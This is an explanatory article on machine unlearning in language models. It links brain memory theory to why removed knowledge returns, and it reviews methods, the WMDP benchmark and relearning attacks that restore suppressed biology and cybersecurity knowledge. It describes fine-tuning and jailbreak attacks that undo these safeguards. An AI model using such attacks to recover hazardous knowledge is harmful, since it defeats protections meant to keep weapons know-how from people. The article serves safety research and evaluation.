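# Fast and slow components in language models, and why unlearned knowledge comes back

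## Two speeds of learning in the brain, and what it means to remove knowledge from a model

Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. Some developers want it to honour deletion requests under privacy law or to remove copyrighted books. Others want to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. In principle, a developer could delete the relevant text from the training data and retrain from scratch, but for a large language model that costs far too much to do each time. Researchers therefore look for a short procedure that changes the finished model.

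How thorough unlearning must be depends on who can get at the weights, the numbers that training sets. A company that runs a model on its own servers gives outsiders only the outputs, or at most a fine-tuning service that it can supervise. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed unlearning as a defence mainly for such companies. An open-weight model is a harder case, because anyone can download it and keep training it. No method can stop people who already have a library of hazardous documents from training the model on them. It is fairer to ask that unlearning leave them no better off than if they had started from a model that never saw the material. Published methods mostly fall short of this, because light fine-tuning often brings back much of the knowledge.

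Complementary learning systems theory, an account of memory in mammals, suggests one possible reason why unlearned knowledge comes back. According to the theory, the brain has a fast component, which stores a new item after one or a few exposures, and a slow component, which changes little with each experience and holds what many experiences have in common. Durable knowledge ends up in the slow component. If a language model has anything like this division, a short run of unlearning might change the model's behavior but leave the slow component mostly unchanged.

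### The amnesia behind the theory

*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) starts from the effects of losing the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, and the tissue around it. The best-known case is HM, a patient whom Scoville and Milner described in 1957. Surgeons had removed large parts of that region from both sides of his brain. His memory was profoundly impaired for anything that happened after the operation and for the weeks and months before it, but his intellect and older memories seemed intact.

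Patients with this damage can still learn skills and regularities that build up over many trials. They improve at tracing a figure in a mirror, and they judge as well as anyone whether a new item follows the same grammar as a list they have studied. But the damage impairs their memory for one-off combinations, so they learn arbitrary word pairs far more slowly than normal.

The loss of older memories follows a gradient, which in some severe cases reaches back 15 years or more. In animals, experimenters could choose when to make the lesion. Rats that lost the hippocampal system within a day of an experience performed at chance when tested on it, but those that lost it later did much better. McClelland and colleagues emphasize this result because it implies that something must have built up outside the hippocampus in the meantime. If the brain had instead made two copies of each memory at the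 start, a hippocampal one that fades quickly and another elsewhere that fades slowly, animals left with only the second copy would do worse on older memories.

That build-up is consolidation, the process by which a new memory becomes durable. On the 1995 account, the hippocampus stores an event quickly. Later, during sleep, rest or reminiscence, it reactivates the pattern of activity that the event produced in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Each replay slightly changes the connections in the neocortex. McClelland and colleagues give the example of Neil Armstrong's first words on the moon, which a viewer might have heard at a party for a grandfather's 70th birthday. If the words recur in many settings, the neocortex retains them but not the details of the party.

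### Catastrophic interference

McClelland and colleagues drew on small artificial neural networks to explain why the brain needs a second system if everything ends up in the neocortex anyway. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen had trained one such network on a list of word pairs such as locomotive–dishtowel, then on a second list that paired the same first words with new ones, such as locomotive–banana. People who do this still recall more than half of the first list after mastering the second, but the network lost practically all of the first list before it got a single item of the second right. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference.

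A second simulation shows how interference spreads through organized knowledge. McClelland and colleagues took a network that had learned simple facts about plants and animals (a robin is a bird, a salmon can swim) and taught it about penguins, which are birds that swim and cannot fly. In one run, which they call focused learning, they repeatedly presented only the penguin facts. The network learned them quickly but began to classify all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. In the other run, called interleaved learning, they mixed the penguin facts with the old material. Learning took much longer but caused hardly any interference with the old facts.

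The mathematics of slow learning is simple in the smallest case. Take a rule that adjusts the connection $w_{ij}$ between two units according to their activities $a_i$ and $a_j$:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\,(a_i a_j - w_{ij})$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate. At $\varepsilon = 1$ every new experience overwrites the connection completely. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the connection holds a running average over roughly the last hundred experiences, so it mostly reflects what they share rather than what was peculiar to each. Small steps also help in networks with several layers, because the best change to one connection depends on the values of all the others, and large simultaneous changes undo each other.

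The hippocampus can learn in large steps because it keeps memories apart. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) estimates that any one input activates about 0.5 to 1 percent of neurons in the dentate gyrus, a region of the hippocampus, compared with 7 to 10 percent in the entorhinal cortex that feeds it and a similar or higher share in high-level sensory cortex. If unrelated events activate random sets of dentate neurons, on average at most about 1 percent of the neurons that respond to one event also respond to another, so strengthening the connections for the first barely affects the second. The neocortex uses overlapping codes instead. Dogs and cats produce similar patterns there, so what an animal learns about dogs carries over to cats, even when it is false of cats.

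Replay connects the two systems by presenting a single event to the neocortex many times, mixed with other experience, as in the interleaved penguin run. Studies of rats support this idea. While the rats rest or sleep, their hippocampal neurons repeat firing sequences from recent experience about 20 times faster than the original, and the rats consolidate less when experimenters disrupt those bursts. DeepMind's Deep Q-Network, which learned to play Atari games, borrowed this method by storing recent play and training on random samples from it. Without the store, its performance fell to at most 30 percent of its usual level.

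Kumaran and colleagues also revised the theory in a way that matters for unlearning, proposing that the slow component learns slowly only when new material does not fit what it has already learned. Rats that had spent weeks learning where in an arena to dig for six flavours of food could then learn two new flavour–place pairs from one exposure each, and they remembered them even when surgeons removed the hippocampus two days later. The same rats did not learn this quickly in a new arena. In simulations, the old plants-and-animals network also learned facts that fit its existing structure faster than facts that clashed with it.

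This makes relearning experiments harder to interpret. When an unlearned model relearns deleted facts within a few training steps, the facts may have survived in its weights, or the related knowledge left in place may have made them easy to learn afresh. A baseline model that was never trained on those facts helps tell these explanations apart.

### What a transformer is made of

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, often several dozen. Engineers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each part of a block computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it, so later blocks work on an accumulating sum.

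A block has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text: for each token it scores the earlier tokens for relevance and adds in a weighted mix of what it reads from them. The MLP layer, the feed-forward part, then works on every position separately. In the simplest design its output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i$$

The $v_i$ are value vectors, which are fixed weights, and the $m_i(x)$ are coefficients that depend on the input $x$. Researchers often describe the MLP layer as a store of facts. In this view, a sentence about the Eiffel Tower raises the coefficients of certain value vectors, and those vectors make "Paris" a more likely next word. The same stored vector can affect the output strongly or hardly at all, depending on its coefficient, which matters for working out what unlearning has altered.

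The context window is the text that a model can take in at once. A fact that a user types there can affect the very next answer, but it changes no weights and has no further effect once it drops out of the window.

Pretraining sets the weights by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous shuffled body of text. After each batch, an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual tokens more probable. Because the text is shuffled, pretraining is interleaved learning. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller and usually narrower set of texts, so it is closer to the focused penguin run.

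Low-rank adapters reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. The trainer freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction $BA$, so that the model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ only a few rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1 percent of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. One person with a single good graphics card can often adapt a model with several billion weights this way.

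### Three ways to make a model forget

Most unlearning methods are fine-tuning with an unusual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. They need a forget set, the data whose influence should go, and a retain set, the data on which performance should stay. The oldest idea is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the forget set so that those texts become less probable. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. As Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write it:

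$$L_{\mathrm{GD}} = -L_{\mathrm{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{retain}}$$

Both losses on the right are the usual next-token prediction loss, and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts. The retain term plays roughly the same role in unlearning as interleaving did in the penguin example, mixing in old material while the weights change.

The minus sign makes trouble. Prediction loss has no upper limit, so training can push it up for ever. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show with a toy classifier that the push on an example does not weaken even after the model has stopped predicting it. They then ran plain gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors. The model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. Their remedy, negative preference optimization or NPO, treats each text in the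 forget set as an answer that the model should avoid, and names no better answer to put in its place:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The average runs over prompts $x$ and answers $y$ in the forget set, $\pi_\theta$ is the current model's probability of the answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model's probability, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating gives the gradient-ascent update for each example multiplied by a weight of $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The weight is 1 at the start, when the two models agree, and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. With $\beta = 1$, an answer at a hundredth of its original probability gets a weight of about 0.02. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches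 1 for every $r$, and NPO becomes gradient ascent. The method remains in use, and *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes it as a stabilized form of gradient ascent.

Gradient difference and NPO both act on the probability of the output. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced, acts on the vectors inside the model. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations at a chosen layer, and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ the activations of the original model at the same place. RMU minimizes

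$$L_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) \rVert^2$$

In this formula, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains, $u$ is a random vector of length one and $c$ scales it. Training pushes the activations for hazardous text toward this arbitrary point and keeps those for harmless text where they were. It changes only the weights in what *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls a localized window of MLP layers.

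The RMU formula does not refer to the facts themselves or to where the model stores them. Its target does not have to be random, either. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random target with a vector associated with truthfulness, and two 7-billion-parameter models still unlearned and scored higher on a test of truthful answers.

### WMDP, the usual yardstick

Testing whether such methods work on dangerous material requires questions about it that are safe to publish. Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) to provide such questions. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also uses the biology part, which has 1,273 questions. Academics and consultants wrote the questions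 by working out what an attacker would need to know at each stage. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and the whole set cost more than $200,000.

The benchmark is a proxy because Li and colleagues left out the most sensitive knowledge and asked about things close to it: precursors, neighbouring topics and components. To check this substitution, they compared scores on the public questions with scores on 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to release. Models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. They note that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may lack the reasoning to put the pieces together. They take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge, but this inference is weaker when the low score comes from unlearning.

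An earlier version of the paper reports results for a forerunner of RMU called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning. This method cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, from 65.5 to 29.3 percent on the biology questions and from 42.9 to 24.9 percent on the cybersecurity questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent, although it fell sharply in the virology and computer security sections. Li and colleagues then tested whether the knowledge was still in the model. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the model's activations, and the probes did barely better than chance. They also attacked an unlearned 34-billion-parameter model with an automated search for prompts that break its safeguards. The search got answers from the original model within 50 steps, but only gibberish from the unlearned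 one after 2,500. They concluded that the method does more than mask the knowledge.

### Suppression and removal

Deeb and Roger dispute that kind of inference. They argue that a linear probe can find information in the activations but is too weak to find information that is only in the weights. Probes score poorly on RMU models, yet people have broken these models with hand-written jailbreaks. RMU's objective is another reason to distrust the probe, because it trains the activations on hazardous text to look like a fixed random vector. We should expect a probe that reads those activations to find little, whether or not the knowledge is still in the weights.

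Unlearning can suppress knowledge, so that the model doesn't express it though it is still in the weights, or remove it, so that it can't be recovered from the weights at all. The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by which of the two their designers intend. It lists gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO under removal, and RMU under suppression, although RMU's inventors hoped it would remove knowledge. The intention doesn't determine the result, and *SoK* cites findings that many methods in the removal group may also work by suppression.

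Zhang and colleagues, like much of the field, define successful unlearning as making the model behave like one retrained without the forget set. Meeting this definition doesn't show that the knowledge has been removed, because two models can behave alike on every prompt anyone tries and still behave differently after a little further training.

Deeb and Roger's criterion is about the weights. Take a question with an answer that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) Now imagine a world in which the answer was 1949 and all the training text said so. Train a model in each world, and unlearn the fact in both. If someone who inspects the finished weights can do better than a coin toss at telling which world they came from, some of the information is still there. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and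 $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if and only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

The left side is the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Chance differences between training runs do not count against a method, because they contain no information about $Y$. The criterion covers only facts that one cannot work out from other knowledge, so it excludes skills such as writing code.

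Nobody can compute this quantity for a real pretrained model, since there is only one history to train on. Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack that splits a set of unrelated facts in two, fine-tunes the unlearned model on one part and tests it on the other. High accuracy on the second part means those facts were still in the weights after unlearning. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that they were removed, because an unlearning method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, where training on the other facts would not reach it.

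They also concede that safety doesn't strictly require removing the knowledge. Making it hard enough to reach might be sufficient. But if the weights are open, the knowledge has to stay hard to reach even when an attacker fine-tunes the model, choosing the data and the learning rate and starting again from the same download after every failure.

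## How relearning tests work and how much they recover

A relearning test checks whether a little further training brings back knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. Researchers take a model that can answer a set of questions, apply an unlearning method to the material behind them, and confirm that the model now fails. Then they fine-tune it on a small amount of other text and ask the questions again. If the right answers return, and the model could not have got them from the new text or from general knowledge, the unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge.

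### The design of a test

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives a compact notation for this. The tester picks a target set, which is the part of the forget set to recover, and fine-tunes the unlearned model on a relearning set that shares no items with it:

$$D_{\text{target}} \subseteq D_{\text{forget}}, \qquad D_{\text{relearn}} \cap D_{\text{target}} = \emptyset$$

The tester also fine-tunes a never-trained baseline, a model trained without the forget set, in the same way. Ideally, neither model ends up with the target knowledge. Researchers call this procedure a relearning attack, or benign relearning when the fine-tuning text does not contain the removed knowledge.

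Using different items for relearning and testing is a weak safeguard, because two different texts can state the same fact. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point to an earlier experiment that used the first three Harry Potter books to restore a model's knowledge of the series. Those books answer some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are, so the model may have learned the answers again from the books. Hu and colleagues were stricter in their own tests and allowed relearning text on the same subject only if it answered none of the test questions.

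A model can still work out an answer that is missing from the text it is retrained on. It may also learn new facts quickly where it has kept related knowledge, like the rats in a familiar arena. The baseline model, which was never trained on the unlearned facts, has that related knowledge too. If the baseline improves as much as the unlearned model, the test has not shown that the unlearned model had hidden knowledge of those facts.

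It also helps to fine-tune the original model, from before unlearning, in the same way. Fine-tuning on exam questions teaches a model how to answer them, so the original model's score afterwards shows how high any model could be expected to get.

Finally, the tester has to measure some unrelated ability throughout. Unlearning can damage a model so badly that it answers nothing correctly, in which case a failure to relearn is little evidence about the target facts. Fine-tuning may also repair a damaged model in general, raising its score on the target questions along with every other score, and the tester could mistake this for recovery of the target facts.

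Some researchers skip the separate relearning set and measure how long the model takes to relearn the forgotten data itself. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses this delay to score unlearning methods, and proposes a method that lengthens it by combining gradient ascent with added noise. Deeb and Roger had already objected to such timing because, without a reliable baseline, the number of steps doesn't show whether the model uncovered a fact or learned it afresh. A defence that only slows down fine-tuning would also score well, even if it removed no knowledge.

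### What related text brings back

Hu and colleagues first used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, unlearn 200 question–answer pairs about ten of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. For each author they chose one book, fine-tuned the model on questions that never mention it, and checked whether the model could name it. In the benchmark, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. When prompted to continue the list after the first title, the unlearned model produced "Tensor Law". After fine-tuning on questions that mention only *Promise by the Seine*, it produced *Le Petit Sultan* again. That title is a good test item because nobody could guess it.

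They ran a similar test on Llama-2-7B. They first fine-tuned the model on the Harry Potter novels and discussions of them, then made it unlearn the material by training it on substitute answers. For relearning, they used excerpts that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". After relearning, it answered "Hermione Granger" again.

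In both tests, the missing name came back more than 70 percent of the time after light unlearning. Longer unlearning made recovery harder. On TOFU, the success rate fell for every version of the model after about 40 steps of relearning, perhaps because the model was by then fitting the new text too closely.

For WMDP, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned model on general background paragraphs from public articles, after checking that none of them answered a test question. They took 70 questions, removed the answer options and had a language model grade the free-text answers from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning, close to the level before unlearning. They also unlearned with low-rank adapters on Zephyr-7B, which scored 5.92 before unlearning. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO lowered the grade to between 1 and 1.67, and relearning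 raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2.

These grades probably overstate how much hazardous knowledge returned. The grader judged how relevant and useful an answer looked, and a model unlearned with gradient ascent often writes broken text. Fine-tuning it on ordinary English would raise its grade somewhat even if no facts came back. Results for RMU also depended on the measure. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's answers to multiple-choice questions but could not effectively get it to complete sentences.

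Testing on memorized text avoids the problem of grading. In one such test, researchers had a model memorize and then unlearn an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then fine-tuned it on generated facts about the main characters. Given the first half of each of 15 short passages, the relearned model reproduced much more of the second half than the unlearned model had, especially when the unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO. The fine-tuning data contained no text from the excerpt, so the wording must have come from the model's weights.

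To explain these results, Hu and colleagues look at how most unlearning methods treat a text. The loss is an average over its tokens:

$$L_u(x, w) = \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{i=2}^{|x|} \ell_u(x_i \mid x_{<i}, w)$$

Here $x$ is a text from the forget set, $w$ is the weights, and $\ell_u$ is a particular method's penalty for predicting token $x_i$ from the tokens before it. Training lowers the probability of each token at its position in the text. Nothing in the formula breaks the associations between parts of the text, so a model that relearns the beginning may be able to continue from there.

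They tested this idea on lists of common first names. Llama-2-7B memorized lists in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared several times, and they then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. For relearning they cut each list off at "Anthony", so that the model never saw "Mark". As "Anthony" became more probable again, so did "Mark". How often the pair came back depended on how many times it had appeared in the lists:

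| Relearning | 1 appearance | 3 appearances | 5 appearances | 7 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| Medium | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| Long | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Lists of names are very different from biology, but if the pattern carries over, the associations that appeared most often in training would be the easiest to restore. Those are also the associations that a slow component should hold.

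### Facts that give no hint of each other

Deeb and Roger's test, also from 2024, needs facts that give no hints about each other, whereas "Anthony" is a strong hint for "Mark". One of their datasets has questions about the years of major 20th-century events. Another has MMLU questions grouped into categories with little in common, and a third is a version of WMDP with overlapping questions filtered out. They also made up a set of random names and birth years.

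They divided each dataset into five parts of 157 questions. After unlearning all five, they retrained the model on four parts (628 questions, called $T$) and tested it on the fifth ($V$). A model cannot infer when an invention appeared from the date of an unrelated treaty, but retraining on $T$ can undo a general tendency to hold back answers of this kind. They unlearned the facts as plain text and tested them as multiple-choice questions, because a method that works should remove a fact in every format.

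Their measure compares the unlearned model with the original after both have had the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

The tests covered gradient difference, RMU and training on false answers, mostly on Llama 3 8B, with each method set so that the model lost at most 5 percent of its accuracy on other material. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method. For the birth years, which the model had learned only in a later round of fine-tuning, the rate was much lower with two of the three methods.

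A recovery rate includes lucky guesses, so 88 percent slightly overstates how much knowledge survived unlearning. Suppose the original model gets 65 percent right after retraining. A model with no trace of the facts would still get about 25 percent by guessing, a recovery rate of 38 percent. At a recovery rate of 88 percent, the unlearned model would get about 57 percent, roughly four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original model's score. Each accuracy also has a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points. Neither guessing nor the margin of error changes the conclusion that most of the information was still in the weights.

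Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods fail because they also have to protect the model's other abilities. They made RMU so aggressive that accuracy on other material fell to 25 percent, the level of guessing, but retraining still brought back much of the accuracy on the dates.

As a first check on the test itself, they took a model that had never seen the made-up birth years and trained it on $T$. Its best score on $V$ was 31.2 percent, not far above guessing, so the birth years in $T$ reveal little about those in $V$. This never-trained baseline covers only the made-up facts.

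The second check tests whether retraining can recover knowledge that a model certainly has. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98 percent right. They then froze those layers, so the weights trained on the birth years could not change, and applied unlearning to the second half alone. The retain set was other made-up birth years, so the model had to suppress the answers for some people and not for others. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35 percent, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83 percent. The model scored about the same, 82 percent, on the people it was supposed to remember, so the gap up to 98 percent may reflect general damage from the unlearning rather than facts that the test missed. Deeb and Roger are unsure how well this artificial case represents the ways knowledge gets hidden in practice.

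They also tried their test on RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material to make harmful fine-tuning harder. With a wider search over training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A defender who tested against only one weak attack could easily have concluded that RepNoise worked.

### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

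For facts learned in pretraining, Deeb and Roger had no baseline model that had never seen the facts, because making one would have meant pretraining a language model again without them. That would be expensive, and it is also hard to know what to remove from the training data. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can precisely separate the biology a model should keep from the biology it should lose, or find every document that taught it what it should lose. A model may also infer a fact that no document states, and its score can depend on how a question is phrased.

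They avoided these problems by working with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. Their main example uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The forget set is a tenth of the airplane pictures, chosen because they are unusual. A classifier trained without these pictures gets about half of them right, so a good unlearning method should leave the original classifier doing no better than that.

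Many methods reached that level, but their classifiers did not stay there once training resumed. Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned classifiers on only the retain set, and accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50 percent to nearly 100 percent. The classifier trained from scratch without those pictures stayed at 50 percent under the same fine-tuning. The retain set therefore could not have taught the classifiers to recognize the forgotten pictures, so some influence of those pictures had survived the unlearning.

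The contrast appeared only for unusual pictures. With typical ones, the unlearned classifiers behaved much like the one trained from scratch, presumably because a classifier can recognize an ordinary airplane whether or not it has seen that particular photograph. The same should apply to language models, so a fact that follows from common knowledge makes a poor test item, since a model can get it right without having stored it.

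This is the cleanest evidence that unlearning doesn't remove everything, but it may not apply as well to language models. An image classifier stores something different from a body of facts. The retain set here is also nearly the whole training set, including 4,500 images of other airplanes, while most tests on language models use only a few documents. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that methods that moved the weights further from their original values resisted relearning better.

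### Recovery and collapse in 2026

The models and methods in the 2024 experiments are now old, but newer tests have confirmed that knowledge comes back. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) used twelve methods to make four models unlearn WMDP material, then ran the same short relearning attack on eleven of the resulting versions of each model. Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B got 69.8 percent of the WMDP biology questions right and 65.7 percent on a set of general questions. The table gives the model's scores for six of the methods. Adaptive RMU is a variant of RMU, and SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO.

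| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned | General, unlearned | General, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 65.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% | 28.7% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 27.2% | 24.0% | 25.7% |

Relearning reversed almost all of the loss from the first four methods. RMU had lowered the model's biology accuracy by 36.9 percentage points, and relearning restored 36.5 of them, while the general score did not change. On the cybersecurity questions, relearning restored at least nine-tenths of the lost accuracy for each of the four methods.

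The design is weaker than Deeb and Roger's because the relearning text may have contained some of the answers. That text was a slice of the forget set, and according to *Beyond Forgetting*, the biology forget set includes the papers used to write the questions. The test also lacked a baseline model never trained on the material, which would have shown how much those answers helped. Still, the RMU model answered about 465 more questions correctly after relearning, and a small slice of the papers is unlikely to have taught it that many answers.

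The models unlearned with gradient ascent and gradient difference had also lost their general knowledge, as the last two columns show. They were close to guessing on everything, and Ataee and Triantafillou describe them as collapsed. If the test had reported only the biology scores, these two methods would have looked much more resistant to relearning than any other in the table.

A collapsed model's failure to relearn doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Ataee and Triantafillou used one modest attack and note that a stronger one would recover more. Gradient ascent also badly damaged Zephyr-7B, cutting its general score to 26.3 percent, but the same attack restored more than half of the accuracy the model had lost on biology and cybersecurity. Deeb and Roger's aggressive RMU models also recovered after retraining on hundreds of questions.

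TRIAGE, the evaluation framework that Ataee and Triantafillou propose, tries to spot such differences by looking inside the model. For each weight $\theta_i$ it measures how sensitive the model's prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$ on a body of text $C$ is to a small change in that weight:

$$\hat{F}_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

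It then compares these sensitivities before and after unlearning on three kinds of text: the forget set, closely related material that the model should keep, and Wikipedia articles. A large change on Wikipedia may indicate collapse. RMU changed the sensitivities by 7.05 percent on the forget set, 6.04 percent on the related material and only 0.24 percent on Wikipedia, so it disturbed legitimate biology and computer security nearly as much as the material it targeted.

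Across the eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a larger change on the forget set was associated with more recovery (a rank correlation of 0.65), but this result is easy to overinterpret. Three of the methods had hardly lowered the WMDP score, so there was almost nothing to recover. DPO, a preference method, had lowered the biology score by only 5.7 points, and the model regained all of them. Among the methods that suppressed knowledge without severely damaging the model, the number of points recovered mostly reflects the number lost. Ataee and Triantafillou say that their measure cannot distinguish removal from suppression.

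The results are less informative about larger models. The largest of the four, Qwen3-32B, kept its WMDP scores under nearly every unlearning method, so relearning had little to restore.

### How closely related the new text must be

*Beyond Forgetting* (November 2026 version) reports a test in which the relearning text comes from a different field. Its models had unlearned the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP together. Unlearning with a random target vector, much as in RMU, lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.9 to 26.8 percent. Fine-tuning on a few biology texts from the forget set raised the score to 59.0 percent, and fine-tuning on a few cybersecurity texts raised it to 58.1 percent. Cybersecurity texts don't teach biology, so the recovery from those texts is hard to explain as new learning. The effect was much weaker in the other direction, where biology texts raised the cybersecurity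 score from 25.3 to 33.6 percent, compared with 43.3 percent before unlearning.

The same experiments show that a single failed attack can be misleading. For the version of the model with a truthfulness vector as its target, training on the handful of biology texts lowered the biology score from 29.7 to 25.3 percent. A different attack, which cancels the average difference between the activations of the unlearned and original models, raised the score to 62.8 percent.

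Studies disagree about whether completely unrelated text can restore unlearned knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* found that general biology or cybersecurity text outside the forget set restored it and that Wikipedia articles did not, though it also cites earlier reports of recovery after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Hu and colleagues found that unrelated text had a small effect in their experiment with lists of names. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, while lists of women's names restored it 20 percent of the time and gibberish 9 percent.

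Fine-tuning on grade-school maths problems had a much larger effect in a small set of tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A version unlearned with RMU rose from 28.1 to 69.5 percent on WMDP biology, close to the original 73.2 percent, while its MMLU score fell by about 3 points. Gains varied widely among the other versions. One that had learned to say it did not know gained only 5 points. Another, unlearned with gradient difference, gained 28 points, but its MMLU score rose by 30, so it had probably just recovered from a general collapse in performance. Multiple-choice scores may also overstate the recovery. After a separate attack on the activations of two RMU-type models, only 40 to 47 percent of the newly correct choices came with reasoning that supported them, and a smaller check after the maths fine-tuning gave similar results.

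Part of the disagreement is about what counts as unrelated. The retain set that revived the forgotten airplanes contained thousands of other airplanes, so that result does not show that any data would work. In the Wikipedia experiment, the same collection of articles had served as the retain set during unlearning, so the model had already been trained to process such text exactly as before. Further training on it may therefore have changed the altered weights very little. This cannot fully explain the result, because the image classifiers recovered when trained on their own retain set. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* suggests that similar syntax matters more than a similar topic, in which case ranking data by topic would be the wrong way to measure relatedness.

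The dispute hardly matters for a deliberate attacker, who can easily find harmless text on a related subject, and training on that text often restores the knowledge. It matters more for people who have no interest in the hazardous material. If training on maths problems can undo unlearning, someone who adapts an open-weight model into a maths tutor may restore its knowledge of biological weapons without noticing.

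## Which parts of a transformer could count as fast or slow

If fine-tuning on maths problems can bring back unlearned biology, the biology must have survived somewhere in the model. Complementary learning systems theory suggests looking in the slow component, but researchers disagree about which part of a transformer that is. Some count the context window as fast and all the weights as slow. Others separate attention from the MLP layer within each block, or the pretrained weights from whatever later training added. Still others think ordinary transformers lack a proper fast component, so they build one.

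Part of the disagreement is about the word "fast". It can mean that a part learns quickly, that it soon loses what it learned, or that it holds single episodes rather than general patterns. In the brain theory these properties go together, since the way each system codes its memories limits how fast it can learn, as *Complementary Structure-Learning Neural Networks for Relational Reasoning* (2021) notes. In a transformer they come apart:

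| Part | What it takes to learn an item | How long the item lasts | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | One reading | Until the text drops out | The exact text |
| Attention's trained weights | Usually many training steps | Until further training overwrites it | Rules for matching and moving information, and some facts |
| MLP layers' weights | Usually many training steps | Until further training overwrites it | Common associations, facts and some memorized passages |
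| Low-rank adapter | Minutes to days of fine-tuning | Until someone removes the adapter | Whatever the trainer chose |

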